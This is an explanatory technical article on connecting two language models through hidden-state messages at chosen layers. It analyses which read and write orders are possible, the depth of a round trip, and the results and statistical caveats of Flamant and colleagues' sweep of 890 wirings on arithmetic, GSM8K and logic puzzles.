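In a worked example from Flamant and colleagues, the signal from the auxiliary stayed close to zero until the calculator returned its result, then jumped. They describe this as a selective protocol that the connection learned without instructions. But the training examples specify when the auxiliary may begin a tool call and when the result has to be ready. If there isn't enough time, the examples include extra spaces in the primary's text to make it wait. The gate can therefore learn to open where the text needs a number, without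 detecting that one has arrived.

### Which orders of reading and writing are possible

The primary's read and write layers are $r_p$ and $w_p$, and the auxiliary's are $r_a$ and $w_a$, where a layer's number is the number of blocks completed. A write changes the state at its own layer and the states above it. If a model's write layer is below its read layer, the state that the software reads from that model already includes the other model's message.

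This can't be true of both models at once. Suppose both write at layer 8 and read at layer 12:

1. The message to the auxiliary requires the primary's state 12.
2. The primary's state 12 depends on its state 8 after the write.
3. That write requires the auxiliary's state 12.
4. The auxiliary's state 12 depends on its state 8 after the write, which requires the message in step 1.

Neither message can come first, because each depends on the other. Software might still run this wiring without reporting an error, but Flamant and colleagues warn that the message to the auxiliary would be lost, because it arrives at a layer the software has already passed. Rerunning the auxiliary from layer 8 would change its state 12, and therefore the message already sent to the primary.

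Tang and Lu (2026), in *Turbo Connection*, describe the same problem in a single model. Feeding a token's upper layers into its own lower layers is circular, so the model would have to run its layers several times for each token. They avoid this by sending the upper state to a lower layer at the next token. With these connections, Qwen3-1.7B learned to tell whether a string of digits contains an odd number of ones with 100 percent accuracy, while ordinary fine-tuning reached only 53.78 percent. However, the model can no longer process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel. A one-token delay would also make it possible to connect two models in a circle, but a model could not receive a reply within the same step.

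Without a delay, a round trip works if the primary reads at layer 10 and writes at 15, while the auxiliary writes at 10 and reads at 15. With 24 layers in each model, one token step looks like this:

| Step | Primary | Auxiliary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs blocks 1 to 10 | Runs blocks 1 to 10 |
| 2 | Software reads state 10 | Software writes the translated message into state 10 |
| 3 | Runs blocks 11 to 15 | Runs blocks 11 to 15 |
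| 4 | Software writes the translated reply into state 15 | Software reads state 15 |
| 5 | Runs blocks 16 to 24 and emits a token | Runs blocks 16 to 24 and emits a token |

The auxiliary has five blocks to process the message before the software reads its reply, and the primary has nine blocks to use that reply.

In each model, the read layer can be below the write layer, equal to it or above it. This gives nine combinations:

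| | Auxiliary reads below its write | Auxiliary reads and writes at the same layer | Auxiliary writes below its read |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Primary reads below its write** | messages cross | primary → auxiliary → primary | primary → auxiliary → primary |
| **Primary reads and writes at the same layer** | messages cross | primary → auxiliary → primary | primary → auxiliary → primary |
| **Primary writes below its read** | auxiliary → primary → auxiliary | auxiliary → primary → auxiliary | circular |

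Only one of the nine cases is circular. When the messages cross, the software reads both models before either message can affect what it reads, so neither message is a reply to the other. When a model's read and write layers are equal, the table follows Flamant and colleagues' procedure, in which the software reads the model that goes first before writing to it, and writes to the other model before reading it.

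They also count eight valid combinations, but their written rule allows only seven. It requires the auxiliary's read layer to be strictly below its write layer whenever the primary writes below its read layer, which excludes the tie in the bottom row as well as the circular case. Eight is correct because the software can copy the auxiliary's state at a layer before writing to that layer. The copy doesn't contain the incoming message, so the tie isn't circular. It would be circular if the software wrote before it read.

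Dong, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Parallel Scaling with Interdependent Generations*, built a system in which every exchange reads and writes at the same layer. One model generates several answers to the same prompt at once. After each MLP, an extra attention step lets each answer's current token attend to the current tokens of the others, then adds the result to the state it has just read. It computes all the results from the old states before adding any, so no answer has to wait for another. An answer can respond to a message at the next exchange, one block later.

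With this exchange, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 39.4 percent on seven maths benchmarks after reinforcement learning. It averaged 36.7 percent when ordinary MLPs with the same number of parameters replaced the exchange, so reading the other answers seems to have helped.

### A round trip doesn't always add depth

It is tempting to think of a second model as extra layers for the first, but the number of extra layers depends on the wiring. A signal that starts at the primary's embedding, goes through the auxiliary and returns passes through

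$$r_p + (r_a - w_a) + (L - w_p)$$

blocks, where $L$ is the number of layers in the primary. With the wiring in the example, this is $10 + 5 + 9 = 24$, exactly as many as in the primary alone. The message spends five blocks in the auxiliary but misses five in the primary.

If the primary read at 10 and wrote at 12, and the auxiliary wrote at 5 and read at 20, the path would have $10 + 15 + 12 = 37$ blocks. The auxiliary would have more blocks to process the message, but the message would enter it at a much lower layer than the one it came from. A translation network would have to compensate for that difference, and passing the state directly would probably work less well.

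### When the software reads the auxiliary below its write layer

Swapping the auxiliary's two layers in the example makes it write at layer 15 and read at layer 10. This wiring isn't circular, but the auxiliary's reply no longer reflects the message the primary has just sent. Flamant and colleagues call this a broken round trip and say the reply reflects only messages from earlier tokens.

Even the earlier messages can't reach the reply through the KV cache, because information moves only upwards through the layers. The two wirings compare like this:

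| | Auxiliary writes at 10, reads at 15 | Auxiliary writes at 15, reads at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| States a message can change at its own token | 10 to 24 | 15 to 24 |
| States it can change at later tokens through the KV cache | 11 to 24 | 16 to 24 |
| Does the reply include the current message? | yes | no |
| How earlier messages reach the reply | through the KV cache | only through emitted tokens |

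In the broken wiring, a message stays above layer 15 no matter how many tokens pass. It can reach layer 10 only by influencing which token the auxiliary emits.

This route usually carries very little information because the auxiliary emits filler tokens for long stretches. If it had a 99 percent chance of emitting filler, the choice between filler and anything else would carry only about 0.08 bits on average. Everything else the auxiliary has received stays in its upper layers.

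The broken wiring can still work because using a calculator produces tokens anyway. The operands enter at layer 15, and the nine blocks above can turn them into a tool call. The calculator's result is then added to the auxiliary's text, so it enters at the embedding and can reach layer 10 within the same step. The broken wiring therefore doesn't block the information that the primary most needs.

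In the broken wiring, the auxiliary cannot adjust its reply to the primary's current state. Suppose the primary has written "478" and must write "272" next. With a working round trip, the primary could signal how much of the number it has already written, and the auxiliary could reply with the next digits. Without one, the auxiliary has to send the whole result, and the primary has to select the part it needs. A broken round trip might therefore do more damage in tasks without tool calls, where the models may not have to put the important information into tokens. Flamant and colleagues did not test such a task.

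The reversed order, in which the software writes to the primary at a lower layer than it reads from, has the same weakness. To avoid a circular dependency, the software must then read the auxiliary before writing to it, at the same layer or a lower one. The auxiliary's message to the primary therefore can't include anything the primary has sent, except through emitted tokens. Information still makes a round trip, but it starts and ends at the auxiliary, which doesn't write the answer.

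### What 890 wirings showed

Flamant and colleagues trained the connection separately for 890 valid wirings. They then tested each one on three kinds of problem:

- **Arithmetic:** one operation on two numbers of up to 100 million.
- **GSM8K:** a standard set of school-level word problems.
- **GSM8K-IRL:** the same problems rewritten with professional settings and awkward numbers, so that $20 might become $19.89.

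The primary alone got 36.2 percent of the arithmetic problems right. This table shows how many wirings did better than the primary alone, and how many did so by more than two standard errors:

| Test | Wirings above the baseline | Wirings above it by more than two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 95.4% | 94.7% (843 wirings) |
| GSM8K-IRL | 23.7% | 6.6% (59 wirings) |
| GSM8K | none | none |

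The best of 890 wirings scored 96.5 percent on arithmetic, 60 points above the baseline. Choosing the best of so many usually inflates the score somewhat, but luck can't explain much of this result, because the standard error at that score is only 0.4 points with 2,000 test problems.

The results on GSM8K-IRL are less clear. If the connection made no difference, about 20 of 890 wirings would still exceed the baseline by two standard errors by chance. 59 did, even though most wirings did no better than the primary alone, so some of the gains are probably real. Identifying which ones would require running the 59 wirings again. The standard errors also account only for the choice of test questions, not for randomness in training.

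On GSM8K, the primary alone scored 49.6 percent, while the coupled models scored around 40 percent. These problems mostly involve small numbers, which the primary can often handle without a calculator, and Flamant and colleagues suggest that the messages add more noise than help in these cases. They later trained the connection further with reinforcement learning, which raised one version from 16.1 to 20.8 percent on GSM8K-IRL, but it still scored only 39 to 43 percent on GSM8K.

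The arithmetic results also show that lacking a round trip does little harm on this task. If Flamant and colleagues sampled the valid wirings evenly, about 65 percent of them would lack a round trip from the primary and back. Only 4.6 percent of all wirings failed to beat the primary alone. Even if all of those failures lacked the round trip, about 93 percent of the wirings without one would still have beaten the primary alone.

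### Removing the auxiliary

Training 16 million new parameters on arithmetic might help the primary even without a second model. To measure this, Flamant and colleagues built a control that never runs the auxiliary. It takes the primary's state at the read layer, passes it through both translation networks in turn, and mixes the result back in at the write layer. They trained the control from scratch on the same data, with the same number of parameters.

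The control scored 48.0 percent on arithmetic. The new parameters alone can account for about 12 of the 60 points gained, and the other 48 or so depend on the auxiliary. Flamant and colleagues attribute the gain to the auxiliary's reasoning, but the control removes the calculator along with the auxiliary. Keeping the auxiliary but giving it wrong calculator results, or none, would show how much the auxiliary contributes beyond operating the calculator.

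They ran the same control on logic puzzles about who lives in which house and owns which pet. The models were copies of Qwen3-0.6B, and the auxiliary translated each clue into a constraint for Z3, a program that solves sets of constraints. The primary alone solved 37.5 percent of the puzzles, the coupled pair solved 64.7 percent, and the control solved 7.5 percent.

The control's very low score probably reflects its training more than the value of the auxiliary. In the training text, the primary restates the clues and then writes that its connection to the solver has given it the solution. Without an auxiliary, the primary learns to write out a solution it has never received instead of working one out. The arithmetic control is easier to interpret because each problem has only one operation.

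### Which layers worked best

In most of the best wirings, the primary model read at layers 10 to 15 and wrote a few layers higher. The auxiliary model wrote in the middle or upper part of the stack and read at a later layer. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists 24 layers for this model, so layers 10 to 15 are about 42 to 63 percent of the way up. Flamant and colleagues suggest that the states there already reflect enough context but are not yet committed to a particular next token.

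A smaller experiment gives more direct evidence about depth. It used direct coupling and compared five pairs of layers, with the same pair in both models:

| Pair of layers | Average accuracy on the three tests |
|---|---|
| 6 and 18 | 25–31% |
| 8 and 16 | 25–31% |
| 10 and 15 | 54.9% |
| 10 and 20 | 51.9% |

They do not single out a figure for the fifth pair, 12 and 14. The lower layer seems to explain the difference, since the upper layers of the two poor pairs, 16 and 18, lie between those of the two good pairs. Such a large drop between layers 8 and 10 is surprising because models tolerate swaps of neighbouring layers well. A state from layer 8 may not yet contain the numbers in a form the auxiliary can use, or layer 8 may be too early to write to the auxiliary. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the primary's read layer and the auxiliary's write layer were always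 the same. Reading from the primary at layer 10 and writing to the auxiliary at layer 8, and then the reverse, would separate them.

Flamant and colleagues also varied where they put the extra trained weights. Placing them at the coupling layers gave an average of 46.7 percent, compared with 34.5 percent without them and 22.0 percent with them at layers 3, 5 and 7. A good wiring therefore depends partly on what else the researchers train, and the best layers for a connection with extra weights nearby might not be the best for one without them.

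### Reading the maps of the sweep

To compare the wirings, Flamant and colleagues drew a map for each model, with one cell for every pair of read and write layers. Each cell gives the largest improvement from any wiring with that pair, whatever layers the other model used. The good cells are mostly those where the read layer is below the write layer in the primary's map, and above it in the auxiliary's. Together these conditions give the round trip that starts and ends at the primary, which they had expected to work best before running the sweep.

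Maps of maximum scores can be misleading, because a cell with more tested wirings has more chances to produce a high score. With 24 layers, each map has 576 cells and there are 255,600 valid wirings, and the sweep covers about 0.35 percent of them. If the researchers sampled evenly, a cell where the primary reads at or below its write layer would contain about two tested wirings on average. A cell where the primary reads above its write layer would contain about one, because the rule against circles excludes nearly half of the auxiliary's options.

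If the scores within a cell vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the better of two wirings would beat a single one by 5.6 points on average, even if the order of the primary's layers made no difference. So the primary's map probably exaggerates how much worse reversed order is, although Flamant and colleagues did find it consistently worse.

In the auxiliary's map, the same bias works against the round trip. Cells where the auxiliary writes below its read would contain about one wiring and the others about two, yet the cells with one wiring scored better. The maps are therefore more convincing evidence that the round trip helps than that reversed order hurts. Comparing the average score of each type of wiring would remove the bias from both maps, and the sweep already contains the data needed.

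Results for individual cells are also uncertain because training runs vary by chance. Each wiring took about 17 hours to train, so repeating all 890 several times would have taken a lot of compute, and most have only one run. On the logic puzzles, where Flamant and colleagues trained the same setup with five random seeds, the standard deviation was more than six points. If arithmetic varies even half as much, neighbouring layers in the good region can't be ranked from single runs, though chance is much less likely to produce a pattern that covers half a map.

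A more direct test of the round trip would take one good wiring, such as the one with layers 10 and 15, swap only the auxiliary's two layers, and train both versions several times. The two versions would use the same four layer numbers and differ only in whether the reply can include the current message.

### Using the results with other models

Within one token step, information moves only up the stack of a standard transformer, so no two such models can exchange states through the circular wiring in that step. For the same reason, a message written above an auxiliary's read layer can return to that layer only through an emitted token. A better translation network could not remove either limit.

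The sweep favoured layers 10 to 15, but it used only one pair of identical models with half a billion parameters each, one type of connection and one tool. Scaling those layers by relative depth would suggest reading an 80-layer primary at layers 33 to 50, though nothing in the architecture requires those layers to work well. The best layers might also change with the task, because a calculator needs exact operands, while another tool might need only the general subject of a question.

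Flamant and colleagues took the best layer ranges from arithmetic, scaled them to the depth of Qwen3-0.6B and used them for the logic puzzles. The pair scored 64.7 percent, so the scaled layers were good enough for a second task, but the researchers did not test other layers on the puzzles. They also connected a primary with 32 billion parameters to an auxiliary with 0.6 billion. The connection worked, but they had not optimized which layers it used, and the coupled models still did worse on word problems.
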